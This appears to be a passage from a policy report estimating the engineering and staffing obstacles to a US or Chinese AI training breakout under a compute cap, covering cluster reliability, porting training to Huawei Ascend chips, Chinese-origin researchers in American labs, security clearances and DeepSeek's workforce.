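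Good automation also gives engineers less practice. An engineer who spent all 54 days on Llama 3 would have seen hundreds of routine restarts but only three cases that needed significant manual work. A capable systems programmer probably becomes useful within one run of a few months, but needs several runs, perhaps two years, before anyone would trust them to diagnose silent corruption on an unfamiliar cluster. This is a guess based on how often the hard cases arise, because nobody in these accounts measured how newcomers progress.

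Meta's papers suggest that a few dozen specialists work on the software that moves results between chips, taking on one problem after another with some of the same people involved each time. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) thanks 40 people outside its author list for technical contributions, and another 11 for support and guidance. Ten of those 51 are also among the 23 people listed as authors on the paper about the 98,000-chip test. ByteDance's account has 35 authors and describes software of about 40,000 lines. A group of that size could write 40,000 lines in well under a year. Most of the difficulty was in working out what code to write, and ByteDance has now published much of what it learned.

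Both countries have skilled infrastructure engineers. ByteDance reached 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 chips in 2024 and 97% productive time on 9,600 chips in 2025. These results are at least as good as those Meta published for Llama 3. Neither account describes a ByteDance run close to 100,000 chips. An American breakout at that scale could draw on engineers who have already attempted runs of that size, while a Chinese one might have to solve some of the same problems for the first time. Using Chinese-made chips would add more software work.

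### Whether open software and rented clusters are enough

Arguably, a government no longer needs these specialists, because it can download the training software and hire a cloud company to maintain the machines. The history partly supports this. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* how to combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. They reached 52% of peak speed on 3,072 chips, and anyone can now start from their work.

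Beam is a good test because Reflection started from public code. Its engineers built their own training program on Megatron-LM and took many of the low-level routines from other open projects. Hardware suppliers repaired most of the power faults, and partners fixed several storage problems. By the usual estimate, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. So a company releasing its first open model could use mostly public code for a training run that the draft would forbid.

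Reflection's engineers still had to write a program to assign work to chips, a service to test and repair servers, and code to save checkpoints in the background. Each launch had an owner who froze the code and tried it on a smaller cluster first. During the run, staff took turns on call and kept a shared log of failures, which put into writing what would otherwise remain tacit knowledge.

A bug in an early version of Nvidia's public communication library caused the job to hang instead of stopping with an error when a network card failed. The run needed 103 recoveries over 21.9 days. A typical recovery took about ten minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Near the end, Reflection relaunched the job with the fixes it had collected, and the productive share rose from 73% to 92%.

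Learning these lessons caused little delay at Reflection's scale. If the productive share had been 92% from the start, pre-training would have finished less than four days earlier, and 1.7 of those days went to other work on the cluster. Some of Reflection's engineers may have brought experience from larger companies, so the run is better evidence about the software than about how beginners would manage. Even so, a team that lost three times as much time would have finished less than two weeks late.

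Public tools are a weaker substitute for infrastructure engineers at larger scales. ByteDance's private software was 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM on 12,288 chips, which implies about 41% utilisation for Megatron-LM. In the worked example, ignoring interruptions, the run would take roughly 105 days with ByteDance's software and 140 with Megatron-LM. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes newer open software for sparse models, but its main speed tests stop at 512 chips. A team using it on a cluster 200 times as large would have to find out for itself what fails at that scale.

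Outside expertise is also easier to hire in an open breakout than in a covert one. The Korean project solved its storage problem by sharing its monitoring data with Nvidia and three other companies, and a secret project could hardly do that. If a secret project were training a model only a little above a low cap, its engineers could probably manage alone and lose days or weeks. On 100,000 chips, they could lose months if they had never run anything nearly as large.

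## How much extra software work do Chinese accelerators require?

An infrastructure engineer using Nvidia chips can start from public code that already works, but on Chinese chips, accelerator-software engineers have to make that code run and then make it fast. The published cases suggest this takes a skilled team from a few months to more than a year, depending partly on whether the team is refining an existing model or training a new one. This extra work falls mainly on China, because American companies would break out using chips they already use.

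### The software between a model and a chip

Researchers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, a library in which one line of code can trigger billions of multiplications. The framework breaks the model into operations and passes them to the kernels, compiler and communication library described earlier. The compiler may merge several operations so that the chip doesn't have to store a result and fetch it again.

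Writing a fast kernel is largely about keeping the chip from waiting for data, because AI chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from their main memory. The programmer therefore splits large tables of numbers into tiles that fit in a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and has the chip fetch the next tile while it works on the current one. The best tile size depends on the chip, so a kernel tuned for one chip may be slow on another, and it won't run at all if the two chips take different instructions.

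Engineers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which combines a programming language, a compiler and a large collection of ready-made kernels. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). CANN has its own compiler, library of operations and communication library, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices and another for simpler arithmetic on long rows of numbers, whereas a CUDA programmer divides the work among thousands of small threads. Engineers therefore often have to redesign a CUDA kernel for Ascend instead of translating it line by line.

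CUDA's other advantage is that many people already write code for it. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how well different chips ran DeepSeek's V4 model after its release in April 2026. Two popular open programs for running models worked on Nvidia chips from the first day. On a chip from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, the model at first produced one or two fragments of text per second for each user. AMD's engineers increased that output more than a hundredfold in 26 days, almost entirely by replacing slow general-purpose code with purpose-built kernels.

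Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning V4 for all the chips they tested took thousands of engineering hours. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so this may be only a few person-years. But the work covered only inference (running a finished model), and training is harder to port.

### What porting a training run involves

Developers first have to find out which kernels are slow. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research institute, did this for V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the standard kernels for multiplying tables of numbers kept the Ascend chip's multiplication unit more than 90% busy. The slow kernels were those for sparse attention, the part of V4 that picks out which earlier passages of a text to consult. They took about a quarter of the calculation time, but kept their arithmetic units busy only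 about a tenth of the time, because the chip was mostly fetching scattered pieces of data. A chip maker can supply good multiplication kernels in advance, but can't easily do so for an operation that a developer has just invented.

The engineers must then check that the new kernels give the right numbers. This is awkward because two correct programs can give slightly different results if they add the same numbers in a different order. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's special kernels in TileLang, a language that can produce code for several kinds of chip. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, these kernels can match hand-written CUDA versions bit for bit when engineers need an exact comparison.

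Shan and colleagues describe how an error can go unnoticed even on Nvidia chips. One kernel in Nvidia's program for running models could handle only tables 4,096 numbers wide, while V4-Pro's are 7,168 wide. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch. The program ran for more than a week without crashing, but gave invalid answers. In a training run, an error like this would end up in the model's parameters.

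Communication needs separate tuning. Before the Shenzhen engineers improved their software, moving data between chips took 52% of all kernel time. DeepSeek gives a rule for when software can hide one part of this, the traffic between experts in a sparse model, behind calculation:

**C/B ≤ 6,144 operations per byte**

Here C is the chip's peak speed and B is the speed of its links to other chips. The limit of 6,144 is specific to V4-Pro. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need links of about 163 gigabytes per second, and faster links would bring little benefit. Good software can therefore make up for mediocre links, and DeepSeek tested its method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. But in the Shenzhen run, traffic between experts accounted for only 14.5% of communication time. Most of the rest came from tensor, data and pipeline parallelism, and engineers need other methods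 for those.

Even after this work, the run has to keep going on thousands of chips. When a job freezes on a mature system, engineers usually suspect their own code or a broken part. On a newer system, they also have to suspect the compiler and the communication library, and they may need the chip maker's help to fix them.

### Training runs on Ascend

Huawei has published the most detailed account of training a large model from scratch on its own chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports training a sparse model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips with an earlier version of the software. The amount of text each chip processed per second rose by about 60%, which is consistent with that gain. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), a report on a smaller model, Huawei claims a further relative gain of 35% in utilisation from more tuning.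 Huawei sells these chips, so it had a strong incentive to present them favourably.

The Shenzhen engineers started from lower utilisation and gained more. V4-Pro reached 11.67% utilisation on Ascend with the public training recipe, and 34.22% after they changed how they divided the model and rewrote kernels, partly with an AI tool. The table applies both sets of figures to the previous section's example, a model that needs 5 × 10^26 operations and is trained on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It ignores interruptions.

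| Source of the utilisation figures | Before tuning | After tuning | Run before tuning | Run after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 18.9% | 30.0% | 306 days | 193 days |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | 11.67% | 34.22% | 496 days | 169 days |

Once tuned, both runs were acceptable by the standards of Nvidia clusters. Reflection's sparse model Beam ran at 18% on much faster chips. For a breakout, the main concern is how long the tuning takes. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 and the Shenzhen institute published its results in July, so the institute's engineers needed about three months at most, unless they had the model earlier.

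Here too, the run could start before the tuning was finished. At 11.67% for the first 90 days and 34.22% after that, the run would take about 228 days, two months longer than if the better software had been ready at the start. This assumes that the early software is slow but correct, and correctness is harder to achieve than speed.

The Shenzhen run was also a modest test. It was post-training, and its final stage used only about 10,000 examples. The Shenzhen government said the cluster had 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), which probably describes the same project. A cluster that size avoids many of the failures that occur at 100,000 chips.

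The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site (relayed in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). According to the report, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after its R1 model appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, according to the newspaper's three unnamed sources (quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025)).

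It isn't clear how much of this was a software problem. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that people consider Huawei's software inferior to Nvidia's, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Analysts cited in the same article blamed unstable chips and slow links between them. More kernel engineers could help with slow links, but much less with chips that fail.

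Huawei had published its Pangu results only three months earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that Huawei designed Pangu around the Ascend chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 possible designs and chose the one that would train and run fastest on Ascend. In the simulation, using 61 layers instead of 66 made training almost 15% faster. DeepSeek had developed its designs on Nvidia hardware. A government that broke out by continuing to train an existing model would be in DeepSeek's position, because it would have to keep that model's design.

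### V4 and GLM-5

DeepSeek tried again with V4, but it's uncertain how far it succeeded in training. It didn't disclose which processors it had trained the model on, according to The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology*. Huawei said that its chips had done some of the training (The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). By the autumn, Huawei claimed only that Ascend chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. That part could be most of a pre-training run or a few weeks of post-training.

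Inference went much better. According to TrendForce (2026), the Chinese chip makers Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon all had V4 running on the day of its release. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that it adapted its GLM-5 model to seven Chinese chip platforms. The work it describes is again inference. Its engineers fitted a model with 750 billion parameters into a single Ascend server, mainly by storing the experts' parameters in four bits each, and merged 13 small operations into one kernel. These are real achievements in accelerator software, but weak evidence that the same chips could have trained GLM-5.

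Inference is easier to port than training because it needs only the forward calculation. Training also needs kernels that work backwards through the model to find how to change each parameter. In the Shenzhen run, the backward kernel for sparse attention was one of the slowest. Four-bit numbers are often good enough for running a model but make training much more delicate. A server failure can stop thousands of chips during training, whereas during inference it interrupts only that server's users.

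The distinction is less sharp in reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at problems are inference. Chinese developers who relied on reinforcement learning for a breakout could therefore generate the attempts on Ascend, with software that Chinese companies use every day, and keep their Nvidia chips for adjusting the parameters. They would have to ensure that both kinds of chip gave nearly the same numbers for the same text. Otherwise, the adjustments would be calculated for a slightly different model from the one that made the attempts. DeepSeek made its training and inference kernels match bit for bit, partly to keep post-training consistent. Matching results across two makes of chip would be harder.

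### Who would do the work

An American breakout could use CUDA or the software that Google's engineers already use on Google's own chips. Moving to AMD chips would require some porting, but American companies would have little reason to move while they had enough Nvidia chips. China could also avoid the extra software work by using the Nvidia chips it already owns, unless those were too few or too old. Huawei's output is a separate limit, and supply of its Ascend 950 chip was already tight in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*.

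None of the workforce figures discussed earlier counts accelerator-software engineers separately, but the cases show that many experienced ones work for the chip makers. Huawei trained Pangu, sent engineers to DeepSeek for R2, worked closely with it on V4 and supported the tools that the two companies released in September. Z.ai also relied on close collaboration with the chip makers. If the Chinese government moved Huawei's best kernel engineers to a breakout, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which were all seeking Ascend 950s in April, would get less help using the chips.

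A breakout on Ascend would probably need several dozen such engineers for a few months, though this is a guess based on the size of the tasks above. China almost certainly has more than that. Far fewer engineers can have completed a pre-training run on thousands of Ascend chips, because so few organisations have tried. They would be the hardest for a government to replace.

China also spreads its engineers thinly across chip platforms. Each of the seven platforms that Z.ai supported needs its own low-level software, and kernels written for Cambricon's chips are of limited use on Huawei's. Engineers also have to repeat work across Huawei's own chips. Huawei designed Pangu around the 910B, the Shenzhen institute used the 910C, and DeepSeek developed its newest libraries on the 950. A government could move engineers from all seven chip makers onto one platform, and people who have written kernels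 for one unfamiliar chip should learn another faster than a beginner would. In an open breakout, the benefit of having these engineers available might outweigh the effort lost to duplication.

### Whether export controls are closing the gap

American export controls may have made this labour shortage smaller, because Chinese companies that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to train engineers on domestic ones. Events since 2025 fit that view. In 2025 DeepSeek could not finish a run on Ascend even with help from Huawei's engineers. On 30 September 2026 the two companies released open calculation and communication libraries for the Ascend 950, and direct support for the chip in TileLang. Tom's Hardware reports that the calculation library uses the same programming interface as DeepSeek's Nvidia version. An engineer who knows one can therefore use the other without learning CANN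 in detail, which should allow many more people to work on Ascend.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, already call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. They tested the new chip themselves, so their opinion is more credible than a press release. But their tests measured how individual chips calculate and fetch data, and a training run depends as much on how thousands of chips work together over several weeks. AI Proem's *Part 2*, an analyst's newsletter on V4, is more cautious. It says V4 does not show that CANN has matched CUDA or that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training, but does give developers a demanding model to use in improving CANN.

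The caution seems right for training and too strong for inference. None of the cases here is a complete pre-training run on Ascend by a company other than Huawei. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), with the Ascend 950 as the core hardware in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). This information comes from unnamed industry sources, and DeepSeek's last known attempt of this kind failed. If V5 succeeds, China will have a team outside Huawei that has completed a pre-training run on Ascend, and a later breakout on the same chips would lose little time to porting.

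The date of a compute cap therefore matters. If a cap as strict as MIRI's took effect before a run like V5, Chinese engineers would keep improving Ascend's inference software, because MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running, but they could not legally practice large-scale training. A rough guess from the Shenzhen and R2 cases is that porting and failed starts might then delay a breakout that needed pre-training on Ascend by three to nine months. Under Plan A, companies would keep training large models on whatever chips they had, so most of that delay would disappear before anyone decided to break out.

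## How much do American labs depend on researchers from China?

An American breakout would not require moving software to unfamiliar chips, but it would rely on many people who came from China. At the best-known AI conference, about 35% of authors from American institutions have a first degree from China, and about the same share have one from the United States. In an open breakout, the government could leave nearly all of the researchers from China in their jobs. A classified project would lose most of those who are not American citizens, and some who are citizens might need a year or more to get security clearances.

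### Counting conference authors

Most estimates start from researchers with papers at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025, used them for its Global AI Talent Tracker, which covers the 2019 and 2022 conferences. For 2022, its staff drew a random sample of 186 papers and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. They recorded where each author had studied and where each worked at the time. The 2019 sample had 175 papers and 675 authors.

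The Economist later applied the same method to 600 random papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference. The table compares its results with earlier ones from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, an article by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington.

| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
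|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| At American institutions: first degree from China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| At American institutions: first degree from the United States | 31% | 37% | about 35% |

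ITIF concludes from the 2022 figures that American institutions had come to rely more on Chinese researchers than on American ones, but the one-point difference amounts to roughly four people in a sample of about 364 authors at American institutions. The rise in the Chinese share from 27% to 38% is more reliable, because chance alone would rarely produce a change that large in samples of this size, even after allowing for co-authors often having similar backgrounds.

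MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that American- and Chinese-origin researchers together made up 75% of the authors at American institutions in 2022, up from 58% in 2019. Their combined share was about 70% in 2025, according to The Economist's figures.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang report a second, much larger study of the 2025 conference, covering more than 10,000 of its 25,677 authors. They took career histories from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Ma and Yang find that 57% of the authors took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States.

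The two studies disagree about how American dependence has changed since 2022. The Economist's figure is 35%, three points below MacroPolo's 38%, while Ma and Yang report that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four points. Adding four points to MacroPolo's figure would give 42%. But Ma and Yang place 46% of the 2022 authors in the United States, compared with MacroPolo's 42%, so the baselines don't quite match. Their sample also leaves out authors who had not entered a full career history, and who may differ from the rest. A range of 35% to 42% covers both studies.

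Applied to the whole 2025 conference, that range implies about 2,900 to 3,700 Chinese-origin authors at American institutions. That number could start to fall because fewer people are arriving. Stanford University's 2026 report on AI found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, although more still arrived than left, according to Fortune (2026). But the total would fall slowly as long as most of those already in the country stay.

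Dependence may be lower among the most accomplished researchers. MacroPolo also looked up the 955 researchers who wrote the papers NeurIPS chose for talks in 2022, a group it estimated to be roughly the top 2% of the field. ITIF reports that 26% of them came from China and 28% from the United States, and that 57% worked in America. But the Chinese share was only 10% in 2019, so this group was changing quickly too.

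### Staff at Meta and OpenAI

Companies don't publish the nationality of their research staff, so the evidence on particular labs comes from leaked memos and credit lists. In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers who were joining its new Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by the New York Times (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). In a slightly later count carried by Magzter, which includes Ruoming Pang, whom Meta hired from Apple, eight of 12 recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China.

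Meta's list of eleven hires is too small to show what share of American AI staff came from China, and it is not representative, because Meta was choosing famous researchers from its competitors. But researchers like these are the hardest to replace, and a government that excluded foreign researchers would lose all eleven.

OpenAI's credits for GPT-5 point to a lower share. The Economist found that about 72 of the 483 contributors it examined, or 15%, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff. If those staff made up a third of the list and none had a Chinese degree, the share among the rest would be about 22%.

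Estimates that researchers from China make up anywhere from 15% to 40% of technical staff at the leading American labs would fit these counts, and about a quarter seems a reasonable guess. Conference figures probably overstate their share of the staff who matter most in a breakout. Of 100 Chinese-origin authors who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, but only 41 of the 87 worked for companies. The rest were professors, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The leading labs publish little, and the engineers who keep a cluster running have less reason than academics to write conference papers.

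The figures also have two weaknesses as a measure of who would be available to the American government:

- A first degree is a poor guide to citizenship. A person who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have become an American citizen years ago. Someone who was born in Shanghai and went to college in Michigan may still have a Chinese passport, but MacroPolo would count that person as American in origin.
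- An American employer is not always in America. MacroPolo recorded both where authors worked and where their employers had their headquarters, because the two can differ. Microsoft has long had research labs in China, for instance, and its staff there might be of no use to an American breakout.

### What an open breakout would keep

If the United States withdrew from a compute cap openly, the labs could keep their current staff. American companies do most of their AI work outside the classified system, and withdrawing openly would not have to change that. The government would benefit fully from the labs' foreign staff from the first day.

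Some people would still leave. China's government might call its citizens home, and some Chinese researchers might refuse to help the United States get ahead of their own country. If a lab of 1,000 people had 350 Chinese-origin staff and a tenth of them left, it would lose 35 people. That would set the lab back if the 35 included several leaders, but would otherwise cause little delay.

The government could make the loss of Chinese researchers worse by treating those who remain as suspects. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly labelled China a serious security threat, according to Metz and Tan, who cite his blog. He stayed in American industry because Google hired him. If the government imposed one policy on all the labs, researchers in his position could not avoid it by moving to another American lab.

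### Who can get a clearance

A covert breakout would be a state secret, and the American government normally shares secrets only with people who have a security clearance. Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, reserves clearances for American citizens. An agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular programme, but only to information that the United States would release to that person's own country, and only if investigators can check the person's last ten years. A British researcher might qualify under this exception, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly could not, especially if the project's main purpose was to stay ahead of China in secret.

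A researcher who comes from China for a doctorate may need well over a decade to become an American citizen. Most immigrants must be permanent residents for five years before they can apply for citizenship, and researchers from China often wait years for permanent residence. A lab's younger immigrant staff are therefore the least likely to have become citizens, and many valuable people in AI are young.

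A naturalised citizen can apply for a clearance but must pass the vetting. The national guidelines for these decisions, in force since 2017, treat close relatives abroad as a concern if a foreign government could use them to pressure the applicant. Officials weigh this against the strength of the applicant's ties to the United States. The appeal board for defence contractors has held that applicants with family in a hostile country carry a very heavy burden of persuasion. An applicant with parents in Shanghai can therefore still be cleared, but refusal is more likely and the investigation usually takes longer.

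The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most security clearance investigations, took about eight months on average to complete a new top-secret case in 2025. For someone with parents in China, a year or more is a fair guess. Agencies can grant interim access sooner, but seldom do for people with close relatives in a rival state.

This delay lengthens P, the time needed to gather the people. In the first section's hypothetical 15-month project, P would rise from three months to eight if everyone on the team needed a new clearance. Because the chips already take six months, the total would grow by only two months, to about 17. If the project had to wait a full year for a few essential people, it would take about 21 months.

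A government that planned ahead could avoid much of this. It could clear suitable people before deciding whether to break out, or begin with staff who already have clearances from defence work. It could also let uncleared colleagues continue ordinary data preparation and small experiments at their companies without telling them what the results were for. The citizenship rule comes from an executive order, so a president could change it. A president willing to break a treaty in secret might readily do so, though the security agencies would probably object.

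### An invented lab of 1,000 people

Two cases illustrate how many people a clearance requirement might exclude from a lab with 1,000 technical staff. The low case uses the share of Chinese degrees among GPT-5's contributors, and the high case uses the shares among American-based authors in The Economist's sample. Both cases assume that everyone with an American first degree is a citizen. In the low case, half of the other staff are non-citizens, and a third of the naturalised Chinese-origin staff fail to get a clearance in time. In the high case, these proportions are 70% and two-thirds. The proportions are guesses, because the labs don't publish the citizenship of their staff.

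| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a first degree from the United States | 600 | 350 |
| Staff with a first degree from China | 150 | 350 |
| Staff with a first degree from another country | 250 | 300 |
| Non-citizens from China, excluded | 75 | 245 |
| Non-citizens from other countries, excluded | 125 | 210 |
| Naturalised Chinese-origin staff without a clearance in time | 25 | 70 |
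| **Staff who can join the project** | **775** | **475** |

The project loses between 225 and 525 people. In the low case, more than half of them have no connection with China, because the rule also excludes Indians, Canadians and Europeans. The government could bring some of them back under the exception for limited access. So the danger to a secret American project comes from its dependence on foreign researchers generally, only some of whom are Chinese.

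Even 475 people would be enough for one training project, since Llama 3 took the equivalent of roughly 220 to 450 people. The government could also recruit from several companies. American companies probably employ about 4,000 of the 5,000 technical staff in MIRI's worldwide estimate. If those companies resembled the invented lab, between 1,900 and 3,100 of their staff could join a secret project.

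Losses among the leaders would be harder to absorb. If 20 people at the invented lab could direct a large run and the rule excluded them at the same rate as everyone else, about 10 to 15 would remain. But Meta's list suggests the rate could be higher near the top. A project might also lose all its specialists in a narrow field such as diagnosing silent data corruption, even if it had plenty of staff overall. The remaining team would have to learn that work during the run, which would lengthen R or lower U.

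China would face far less of this problem because few of its researchers are foreign citizens. Carnegie Endowment data show 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. A secret Chinese project would still need to vet people, particularly those with long careers in America.

### Whether espionage justifies exclusion

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that American labs and data centres are badly protected against Chinese theft and sabotage, and that staff with ties to China are one weakness. Even researchers who don't sympathise with the Chinese government can become a risk, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work and officials can put pressure on their relatives in China.

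The strongest recent case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Files like these could help another country's engineers raise the utilisation of their chips and so shorten a breakout, although they would not convey all of their writers' tacit knowledge.

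But the case doesn't show that Google should have refused to employ Chinese citizens. Prosecutors say Ding had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work there while he was in China. Better checks on who enters a building and who copies files might have caught him much earlier, and would also catch thieves from other countries. ITIF accepts that the fear of theft is legitimate but argues for stronger security of this general kind, to avoid alienating Chinese researchers. Metz and Tan also mention that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology, which tighter vetting of employees would not have prevented.

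Earlier prosecutions are also a reason for caution. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. A policy that drives away a hundred honest people for each spy it stops would do a lot of harm, and some of those people would take their skills to China.

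Matt Sheehan, who worked on both the original tracker and the later retention study, therefore argues that the benefits of Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage. Simon (2026) makes a similar case in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. He says American universities and companies have been exceptionally good at attracting foreign students, keeping them through their most productive years and turning their work into American research and new companies.

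Sheehan and Simon can cite the case of Qian Xuesen, which bears directly on a breakout. Qian, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and had a security clearance during the Second World War. The American government withdrew his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties and kept him under restrictions for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. Their opponents can cite Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had passed the security checks for the Manhattan Project and gave the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

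The case for keeping Chinese researchers is much stronger in ordinary competition than in a covert breakout. In ordinary competition, a stolen file may save a rival company some months of work, but the lab it was stolen from still benefits from its Chinese staff's other work. In a covert breakout, one person revealing that the project exists could end it, or at least let the other side start responding many months earlier.

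How far this justifies excluding Chinese-origin researchers depends on how likely each one is to reveal the project. Suppose it employs 100 of them for a year. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. At one in ten thousand, it is about 1%. Excluding all 100 would remove that risk, but if the project then took two months longer, everyone else would have two more months to leak and inspectors two more months to find it. Exclusion would probably do more harm than good at the lower rate, but might be worth the delay at the higher one. Nobody knows the true rate, since convictions cover only the people investigators caught.

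In an open breakout, the government would have no such secret to protect, so it would mainly need to stop people from copying the model and the training software. It could do that by restricting access to the files and logging every copy, without losing a quarter of the workforce.

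## How strong is the workforce that China trained at home?

China could staff a breakout almost entirely with its own citizens, many of whom learned the work without leaving the country. More than half of DeepSeek's authors with a known career record have been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. About a dozen Chinese companies can afford large training runs, and together they employ far more people than one breakout needs. But few of those people have worked on a cluster of close to 100,000 chips.

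### Two studies of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, identified the 223 people named on five DeepSeek papers, from the one on the company's first language model in January 2024 to the one on R1 a year later. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a public research catalogue that records the institutions researchers list on their publications. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55.2%) had listed only Chinese institutions.

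The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added the V3.2 and V4 papers, which raised the number of authors to 356. It identified institutions for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. That share had barely changed, although the group had grown by more than half.

The other 85 authors, nearly a quarter of the total, have no known institution. If all of them had spent their careers in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. Ten of the people missing from the 2025 figures had a profile but no institution, and had published an average of 4.4 works each. They were probably beginners, who have had less time to go abroad, which suggests that the true share is above 53.5%.

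Catalogues like OpenAlex can also confuse people who share a name. For instance, two prominent AI researchers are named Yao Shunyu; one moved from Anthropic to Google and the other from OpenAI to Tencent. The 2025 study places one DeepSeek author at a children's hospital in Boston and lists past links to the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. It also classes Wang Bingxuan as having moved to the United States and stayed. Yet he is an author of all five papers, and 冯 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody at DeepSeek Starts a Company") that he left DeepSeek for Tencent in late 2025. Mistakes like these attribute foreign careers to people who may never have left China, which makes the home-trained share look too low.

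Other errors make it look too high. A job abroad appears in the catalogue only if the person published while there. The author lists also include people who don't do research. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. Such staff are less likely than researchers to have studied abroad.

Zegart and Johnston single out the 31 people who worked on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team. Membership doesn't necessarily indicate leadership, because one of the five papers, on a model for writing code, had only 39 authors. Anyone who did not work on that paper was excluded, even if they had kept the V3 training run going.

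In the update, 31 people are again on every paper. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known institutions had been only at Chinese ones, but in the update, only ten of the 31 had. A few may have taken posts abroad, but changes in the catalogue are a more likely cause. Both counts suggest that DeepSeek's regular authors have somewhat more foreign experience than its other authors.

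The 2025 study also compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people named on OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 set out to match.

| Group, early 2025 | Average citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 |
| DeepSeek's Key Team | 1,554 | 501 |
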